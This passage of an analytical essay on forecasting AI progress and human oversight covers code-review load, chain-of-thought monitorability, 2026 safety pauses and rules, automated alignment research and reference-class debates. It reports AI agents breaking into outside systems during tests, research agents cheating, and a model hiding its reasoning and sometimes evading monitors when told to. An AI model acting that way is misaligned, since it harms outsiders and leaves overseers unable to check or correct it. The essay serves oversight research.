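It isn't clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that such short-run measures miss many defects and don't show how hard the code will be to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so review has probably changed less at most firms.

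*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) covers far more organisations but only four quarters. It compares public software projects at 224 organisations in early 2024 with the same projects from October 2025 to June 2026. The amount of code each regular contributor submitted rose by a median of 183 percent. People still reviewed about 80 percent of submissions with no detected use of AI, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines on those submissions fell to 46 percent of the early-2024 level. On submissions that showed signs of AI, they fell to 36 percent of that level.

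With 2.83 times as much code and 36 to 46 percent as many comments per line, the total number of comments is between 1.0 and 1.3 times what it was before. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with pooled averages, but it suggests that reviewers are writing about as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code. He and colleagues found something similar at their company, where the median reviewer commented on about three submissions a month throughout. The lower rate of comments per line is only a warning sign, because AI may also write tidier code that needs fewer comments.

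### Can monitors still read the reasoning?

Many recent models write a step-by-step text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI can spot signs of trouble by reading it, if it reflects what the model is doing. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how well monitors can detect what a system does.

OpenAI publishes a related score for how often a model can change its written reasoning on request. A tester might ask it to solve a genetics problem without writing the word "chromosome". A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the first two scores in the next table, and Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the others.

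| Model | Reasoning changed on request | Length of reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750–1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750–1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750–1,250 tokens |

A token is a word or part of a word, and 10,000 characters is roughly 2,500 tokens. Models are worse at controlling longer reasoning, which makes the first two scores lower than they would be at the shorter length. Only the scores for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra are therefore comparable. The odds of success rose 11-fold from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and 8-fold from GPT-5.6 to Astra. Another 8-fold rise would give the next model a success rate of about 93 percent.

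There are good reasons to doubt that forecast. When OpenAI introduced the score in March 2026, an accompanying study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, scored 36.1 percent, while most newer models scored below 10, so the score doesn't simply rise with time or ability. The study also found that training on problems with checkable answers cut models' control over their reasoning more than tenfold. A reader in March could reasonably have expected the problem to shrink as developers did more of this training. But in November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reported that training by trial and error can increase that control.

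The evidence that AI is becoming harder to monitor is stronger than the evidence on how fast this is happening. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating, can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors. Pachocki and his colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable, though they call their measures imperfect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, also reports, from outside OpenAI, that several of the properties that make AI monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models.

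Astra also seems to misbehave less. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Monitors can flag only the misbehaviour they notice, so a drop in flags is less reassuring when monitors are becoming less reliable. But Astra also did better at staying within its limits in OpenAI's other tests, and most of the evidence that it can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to try. Less misbehaviour reduces the need for oversight, but Astra's reasoning also reveals less, which makes oversight harder, and nobody has measured the two changes on a common scale.

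### Access and legal powers

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The next table lists the main steps that companies and governments took that year, some of which they had planned long before.

| Date | Step |
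|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | California starts requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 31 August 2026 | Anthropic says it has halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks |
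| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic promises to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon follows |
| By 25 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and other tool-using work by its most capable models |
| 29 September 2026 | Six technology companies sign a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors |
| November 2026 | Developers have to start registering under New York's RAISE Act |
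| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

The companies decided when their pauses began and ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. A month later, according to the Associated Press, the company said it would not resume the work it had paused in September until it was confident in additional safeguards. The pauses show that a company can stop for weeks when it is alarmed, which many people had doubted. There have been too few pauses to show how often companies will stop, or whether they will do so if it means losing their lead.

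Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a limited version of this. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company's promise includes testing whether its staff understand the work their AI produces. Companies can also reduce evaluators' access. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process its models' full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Trends depend on comparable evaluations, because a change in test conditions can look like a change in the models.

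European Union law also strengthened oversight in one way and delayed it in another. Under its new power, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But six days before that power took effect, another law postponed the EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Among other things, those rules require that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its abilities and limits. Most of the rules were due to start in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027 or August 2028.

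A forecaster could count laws or promises, but a voluntary accord would then count as much as a power to impose fines. The timing of new oversight also depends heavily on incidents, as it did with steamboats and railways.

### AI that does safety work

Anthropic has tested whether AI can take over some AI safety research. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude looked for ways for weaker AI models to supervise the training of stronger ones. In August, Anthropic reported a broader experiment on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, Claude read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the results to improve its next attempt.

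Anthropic measured success as the share of the gap to a perfect score that Claude closed. For example, new training that raises a model's score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap. Claude improved all ten behaviours and closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison is unfair to the humans, who had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one. Anthropic sees the result mainly as a reason to let Claude find promising methods that people can refine.

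Another test more closely resembled the problem of supervising a stronger system. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

This is impressive, but it depends on having good tests. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive further training. It also checked only a limited set of other abilities for damage. A person still has to decide whether a high score means a model is safe. Strictly speaking, better training reduces the need for oversight but doesn't help people understand models.

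The same project also used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to check the research agents' work for cheating. It read about 1,600 records and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. At half an hour per record, one person would have needed about 20 working weeks to read them all. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal bad behaviour in its written reasoning, but warns that this might not hold for future models. If models' reasoning becomes less revealing, this kind of monitoring will become less effective just as people need it more.

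### Two projections

At He and colleagues' company, submissions grew about 2.7-fold a year and reviewers about 1.4-fold. If humans keep doing the reviewing and those rates hold for three more years, 1,000 submissions and 10 reviewers would become about 20,000 submissions and 29 reviewers. Each reviewer would have nearly 700 submissions instead of 100, and about a seventh of the time for each. The true numbers could be very different, because this projection extends roughly a year of growth at one company over three years. It is more certain that submissions can grow faster than the number of reviewers, because training a competent reviewer takes years and copying an AI programmer takes seconds.

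Suppose that AI reads everything first and passes on only the submissions that need human review. To keep each reviewer at 100 submissions, the AI would have to clear about 17,100 of the 20,000 itself. If 1 percent of those contain a serious flaw and the AI misses one flaw in ten, 17 serious flaws get through. To let only one through, it could miss no more than one in about 170. AI-assisted oversight can therefore grow as fast as AI output, but the number of missed flaws will grow too unless the AI's error rate keeps falling.

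People miss flaws too, so AI reviewers don't have to be perfect to be useful. But an AI reviewer's mistakes may be harder to catch if the same model wrote the code and has the same blind spots. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read what another had produced. A company could use an older, more trusted model as the reviewer instead, but the two models would then differ in ability. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that in games between AI models, oversight succeeds less often as the gap in ability widens.

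The projection based on human labour is bleak, and the evidence for it is fairly solid. The more hopeful projection depends on whether the AI reviewers can be trusted, which is much harder to measure than their speed. Developers can gain some confidence in the reviewers by planting known flaws and counting how many they find, but this is weak evidence that they would find flaws nobody has thought of.

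### Will people still be able to check?

Both projections assume that human reviewers stay as skilled as they are now. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* argues that they won't, because people keep their skills by practising and AI is taking over the work that gives them practice. A lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI, instead of writing them, may stop noticing what a contract leaves out.

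Its main evidence comes from flight-simulator studies, in which professional pilots who relied on automated warnings made errors about 55 percent of the time, even when the information they needed was available. These pilots were fully trained, so the studies show too much trust in a machine rather than a loss of skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite a more relevant experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, without being much faster on average. This is good evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, but the experiment didn't measure how quickly experienced reviewers lose one.

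Chan and colleagues offer an opposing analogy from programming. Few programmers today could write their software in a processor's own instructions, yet they build far more complex programs than people did when everyone worked that way. They can do this because the tools that translate their code very rarely make mistakes. People can safely lose a skill if whatever replaces it is reliable enough, but current AI systems are much less predictable than those tools.

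### How to track the gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for following the automation of AI research and its effects, including the gap between the oversight it needs and the oversight it gets. These five bear most directly on oversight:

| What to track | What the company would record | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI permissions | Which actions AI may take without human approval | Among the easiest |
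| Researchers' time | How much of it goes into checking AI's work | Among the easiest |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to undermine real research, and how seriously | Moderate |
| Planted sabotage | The share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's safeguards catch | Moderate to high |
| Defects in AI output | The share of AI's work with defects, grouped by how closely people had checked it | Highest |

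Counting defects by how closely the work was checked comes closest to measuring the gap itself. If lightly checked work has many more defects than closely checked work of the same kind, the company is checking too little. The work must be of the same kind because reviewers sensibly spend more time on risky changes. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report the more sensitive metrics to governments confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

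Bodkin and colleagues object that defects are found only after the oversight has failed, and that none of these metrics includes a threshold at which a company should stop. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain it without help from AI. If those people can't explain it, the company would have to halt that work, and any release that depends on it, until somebody understands it.

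The audits would also produce a number that researchers could follow over time. If a share f of the company's projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25 percent, 17 audits would find at least one failure 99 percent of the time. That is enough to detect a problem but too few to track a trend, because the measured failure rate would typically be wrong by about 10 percentage points. Reducing the typical error to 3 points would take around 200 audits for each measurement. Bodkin and colleagues have not yet tried the method at an AI company, and they expect the grading to need work once somebody does.

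## Which past cases are evidence about AI

Forecasters who expect AI progress to continue or stop usually have an earlier trend in mind. This section lists the main candidates and ends with two AI records.

| Quantity | Length of record | What happened | Cause of the departure | Could people have foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of solar panels | Since the 1950s | Kept falling | No lasting departure | – |
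| Components per chip | 16 years by 1975 | Doubling slowed from one year to about two, then continued for decades | Designers had used up the wasted space | Yes, Moore did |
| Clock speed of chips | About 30 years | Levelled off in the mid-2000s | Leaking current and heat | The cause, but hardly the year |
| Airspeed record | About 20 years of jets by 1965 | Stopped in 1976 | Nobody would pay for faster aircraft | Partly |
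| Power of explosives for their weight | About 1,000 years | Jumped in 1945 | Nuclear fission | Yes, from physics but not from the trend |
| World population | About 1,900 years | Growth sped up, then slowed from the 1960s | Smaller families | Hardly |
| Productivity of American factories | About 30 years | Surged in the 1920s | Owners rebuilt factories around electric motors, among other causes | The gain perhaps, but not the date |
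| Deaths per airline boarding | Since 1968 | Halved about every nine years | No lasting departure | – |
| Safety laws for steamboats and railways | Several decades | Came in steps | Disasters | Only roughly, where a remedy existed |
| METR's time horizon | Since 2019 | Doubling time fell from about seven months to under four | Probably reasoning models | A few people expected a speed-up, but too early |
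| Code submissions per human reviewer at one company | 28 months | Doubled | AI helped write more code | Largely, since managers had set a goal of doubling output |

In nearly every case where the trend changed course, the plotted data did not include the cause. People who understood the causes could sometimes predict a change, but they were much worse at predicting the year it would happen.

AI differs from most of these cases because it could take over the research that improves it. Engineers use computers to design chips, but people did most of the thinking behind Moore's law. The closest parallel is world population, where growth also led to more growth, and that is where extrapolation failed worst.

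### Four groupings

Someone who groups AI with solar panels and computer chips will expect its scores to keep rising at about the present rate, with forecast errors that grow quickly after a few years. Electric motors and office computers, which economists call general-purpose technologies because nearly every industry finds a use for them, suggest that AI's large economic effects will come only after firms have spent years or decades reorganising. Hanson groups AI with farming and industry, each of which sped up economic growth enormously. If AI belongs with steam boilers and airliners, people should expect accidents and weak early laws, followed by better laws and falling risk.

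Several of these forecasts could be right together, because they concern different quantities. AI scores could rise on schedule while firms adopt AI slowly and regulators lag behind both. The forecasts conflict mainly about output. Motors and computers raised productivity growth by a few percentage points at most, whereas a change like the arrival of farming or industry would speed up growth 60- to 250-fold. Data on motors or farming can't show which group AI belongs to. A forecaster has to decide that from what she thinks AI will be able to do, and her decision largely determines her forecast.

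Even within one grouping, adding one doubtful case can move a forecast by more than sixty years. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson counts how often the economy doubled in each era. It doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and, by 2008, ten under industry, so another transition seemed overdue. But if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier era, with 16 doublings, the next transition comes around 2075.

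Holtz, commenting on a later model of this kind, objects that calling two transitions "phase shifts" implies a law nobody has found. Erdil replies that assuming present growth will last also needs justification. Erdil is right, but his reply supports uncertainty about long-run growth more than any particular date.

### The outside view

Hanson's argument for relying on past transitions draws on research into planning. *Inside vs. outside view* cites a 1993 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A person takes the inside view when she predicts from the details of the case itself, and the outside view when she predicts from how similar cases turned out.

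There is good evidence for the outside view in everyday planning. In one experiment that Yudkowsky describes in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished one day before. Asked about similar work in the past, they said they had finished it one day before the deadline, so predicting from that experience would have been accurate. The evidence from forecasting world events is harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the project's randomised trial of a one-hour training course. The course taught the outside view together with probabilistic reasoning and ways to avoid bias, so the trial could not isolate the outside view's effect.

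Hanson thinks people keep trusting the details of their own case even after someone warns them, partly because details let them show off what they know. They explain why their case is an exception, as investors did during the internet boom. He expects similar excuses about AI.

Yudkowsky replies that the students had many past essays that closely resembled the next one, while for AI Hanson has only a handful of transitions spread over hundreds of millions of years. Others can choose different cases, which Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". One commenter, for example, had classed belief in an AI singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky says that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the start of human design, after which predictions of business as usual would have looked absurd. He would trust a class only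 if the new case differs from its members no more than they differ from each other.

This is a good test, but a loose class can pass it too easily. Farming and steam power have so little in common that AI would hardly stand out beside them, and for the same reason they give little guidance about AI. Short extrapolations of a measured trend do better on this test. Farmer and Lafond studied technologies ranging from beer to DNA sequencing, and one error formula described them fairly well. An AI benchmark could reasonably be added to that list, though it would be an odd addition, mainly because of its units.

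Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's other arguments. He thought they disagreed about which concepts were well grounded, and he asked for the track record of people who had made forecasts with abstractions such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". The request was fair, and Yudkowsky had no long record of such forecasts to offer. But *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also fairly points out that the planning research justifies correcting a known bias, and that nobody has identified a bias that a list of growth eras would correct.

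Kokotajlo would rather drop the term “outside view” altogether. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he lists eight things that people call the outside view, including trend extrapolation, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound weird. One well-known AI forecast appears on both this list and his list for the inside view. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and he worries that people rely on the good reputation of reference classes to justify much weaker reasoning.

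Kokotajlo says he loves both reference classes and trends, but he wants people to say which method they are using so that others can ask how many cases there are and who picked them. One reviewer defended the old terms, arguing that reasoning from patterns differs from reasoning about mechanisms. That seems true, but a forecaster can keep the distinction and still answer Kokotajlo's questions.

### Right about the hardware

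In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010. He estimated that a human brain works at roughly that speed, so he expected human-level AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, as Yudkowsky notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but no one had built human-level AI.

Yudkowsky argues that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec extrapolated only the first, which was the only one with a graph. As people learn more, they need less computing power, and at some point they will need less than is available. A forecaster can therefore expect AI eventually without being able to say when.

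Yudkowsky also thinks the brain is a bad reference class for computing. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He says they use computation just as differently.

Yudkowsky mainly criticized a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computing it would take to train a network comparable to a brain. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052. It assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed every two to three years. Yudkowsky points out that, at this rate, methods became about fifty times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers with 2006 methods and fifty times the computing power could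 have matched the AI of 2021, which he does not believe.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander revisits the report and credits it with foreseeing that larger models would keep improving and that an AI boom would follow, but he says its date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. Most dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Yudkowsky had argued that such estimates would tend to be too late because people keep finding methods that need less computing power, and so far that looks right. But he was too harsh in calling the whole exercise useless, because a reader who believed the report in 2020 would have been better prepared for the next five years than most people were.

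Yudkowsky's exchange with Ray Kurzweil matters more for today's trends. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace for decades after AI matched people. Yudkowsky objected that human thinking had produced Moore's law, so the pace should change once machines did the thinking thousands of times faster. The same objection applies to extending any AI trend past the point where AI does most AI research.

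### As long again

A forecaster who distrusts every comparison can treat AI as a black box and fall back on Lindy's law, the rule that an unexplained trend should last about as long again as it already has. Alexander's 22 percent chance, in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, that AI's seven-year trend ends within two more years depends on an assumption about how long trends last, known as a Pareto distribution. Under it, the chance that a trend of age T continues for at least t more years is

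(T / (T + t))ᵃ

Alexander's figure of 1 − 7/9, or about 22 percent, assumes that a is 1, but other values also give Pareto distributions. If a is 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 40 percent and its median remaining life is 2.9 years. If a is 0.5, the chance is 12 percent and the median is 21 years. Alexander says he doesn't know what the distribution would mean for AI.

"As long again" is also a median, not an average. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021), a paper about how long alien civilisations might stay detectable, notes that distributions with tails this heavy have no finite average. It also explains that older things tend to outlast younger ones if the risk of ending falls with age, as it often does for technologies that have survived their early years. If the risk is constant, age makes no difference, and if it rises, an older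 trend is nearer its end. Spending on AI cannot keep multiplying for long, so at least part of the risk to AI's trend is rising, and to that extent the rule overestimates how long the trend will last.

*Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) recommends the rule for cases where people know little about lifespans. Even then, they need to know when the trend began. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists several landmarks that could serve as a starting point, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), chatbots and reasoning models. The next table keeps *a* at 1 and changes only the starting date.

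| Trend dated from | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Chance it lasts at least 4 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 12.5% | 78% |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 years | 18% | 69% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 64% |
| 2022, chatbots | 4 years | 33% | 50% |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 33% |

A forecaster can therefore get nearly any answer between "probably not soon" and "an even chance" by choosing when the trend began. The later dates are less alarming for AI companies than they look, because the rule predicts when a trend will change, and the trend might speed up. Someone who dates the trend from 2024 does so because progress got faster then.

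Measuring in years is also arbitrary. METR's time horizon has doubled roughly 15 times since 2019. If the rule applied to doublings, the median would be 15 more doublings, which would take about four and a half years at the latest rate of one every 3.6 months. The chance of a change within two years would then be 31 percent instead of 22.

Alexander uses the rule mainly to shift the burden of proof to anyone who says the trend will stop before some frightening level. They should either offer a model of the trend's causes or explain why the default doesn't apply. That is reasonable, and people who say the trend will continue for ten years should give the same kind of explanation.

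### Which height matters?

If Anyone Builds It objects that even if the trend continues exactly as forecast, nobody knows how far it must go before AI can kill everyone. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if people knew this law to be true, they would know only that the danger was growing, and couldn't calculate the date without knowing the present minimum.

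The faster the trend, the less this ignorance affects the predicted date. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon somewhere between one working week (40 hours) and one working year (2,000 hours). That is a 50-fold range, or 5.6 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the range spans more than three years, but if it doubles every 3.6 months, it spans only 20 months. Yudkowsky has an imagined Moravec argue similarly that a thousandfold error amounts to only ten years of Moore's law.

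His answer is that Moravec was measuring the wrong thing. The same objection applies here, because the calculation assumes that danger depends on the time horizon, and it might instead depend on an ability that no benchmark covers. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. It omits programming, mathematics and answering questions, which were among the most prominent abilities of 2025, so someone extending the trends of 2016 would have had no trend line for them.

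Defenders of extrapolation reply that rough trends still beat unaided judgment. The record supports them on quantities that already follow a trend. Simple models predicted costs better than energy experts did, and a plain extrapolation beat individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament. Alexander adds that the United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they continued to fall, though he was collecting embarrassing examples, so this isn't a fair sample. But none of these comparisons tested whether anyone could say what reaching a given level would mean. Forecasters need judgment for that whichever method they prefer, and the trend only indicates how soon they will need it.

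### Can the same methods forecast oversight?

Human oversight of AI offers much less of a record to extend than capability does, and it grows for different reasons.

| | Capability | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Customers pay for better models, and the revenue buys more computing power | Mostly a cost to AI companies, with some public money |
| Feedback | Developers can often see at once that a program fails or an answer is wrong | A missed flaw can stay hidden, and good oversight may look like nothing happening |
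| Measurement | Comparable scores for several years | 28 months of data at one company, and scattered tests |
| Political decisions | They matter indirectly, for example through power stations and chip exports | Legal powers depend on them directly and often follow disasters |

Hanson makes the best case that human control will grow along with AI capability. In *An Outside View of AI Control*, he argues that people have always learned to control devices and organisations mainly by watching real ones go wrong. Nobody a thousand years ago could have worked out much about how to control a modern company. As AI systems spread, people will see more failures and find more remedies, so he expects control to improve roughly as fast as the software itself. A badly controlled system mostly harms the people who rely on it, so they have a reason to fix it. He also expects software to supervise other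 software, under laws and contracts that can protect people too.

Some evidence from 2026 supports this. AI now reviews much of the code that AI writes, and Claude has found training methods that reduce deception in small models. Companies can also sell more AI agents if customers are willing to let them work unsupervised, so customers will pay for some kinds of oversight. Insurers had a similar financial reason to inspect steam boilers.

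But Hanson described a mostly peaceful world without a sudden intelligence explosion, in which failures cause local damage. He also thought advanced AI was probably centuries away, which would leave plenty of time to learn. The incidents of 2026 fit his account badly in one respect, because when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, many of the people harmed had never chosen to use those agents. A company has less reason to prevent damage to outsiders unless a court or a government makes it pay.

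Learning from real failures also takes time, and a fixed delay matters more as AI improves faster. Suppose oversight always suits the AI of a year earlier. If capability doubles every seven months, the AI in use is 3.3 times as capable as the AI people know how to oversee. With doubling every 3.6 months, it is ten times as capable, and people would have to learn each lesson in about six months instead of twelve to keep the ratio at 3.3. (This treats capability and oversight as sharing a scale, which they don't, but the effect of the delay doesn't depend on the exact units.) Hanson's claim that control will speed up with software is in effect a claim that the delay will shrink this way.

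Automated monitoring might speed up along with AI, because developers can test a monitor within days and run as many copies as they can afford. Training reviewers, passing laws and building up an inspectorate are much less likely to speed up, and none of them has done so with AI so far. Hanson warns that when the world speeds up, those who don't speed up with it face more risk unless they have faster allies. For people overseeing AI, those allies would mostly be other AI systems, which somebody also has to check.
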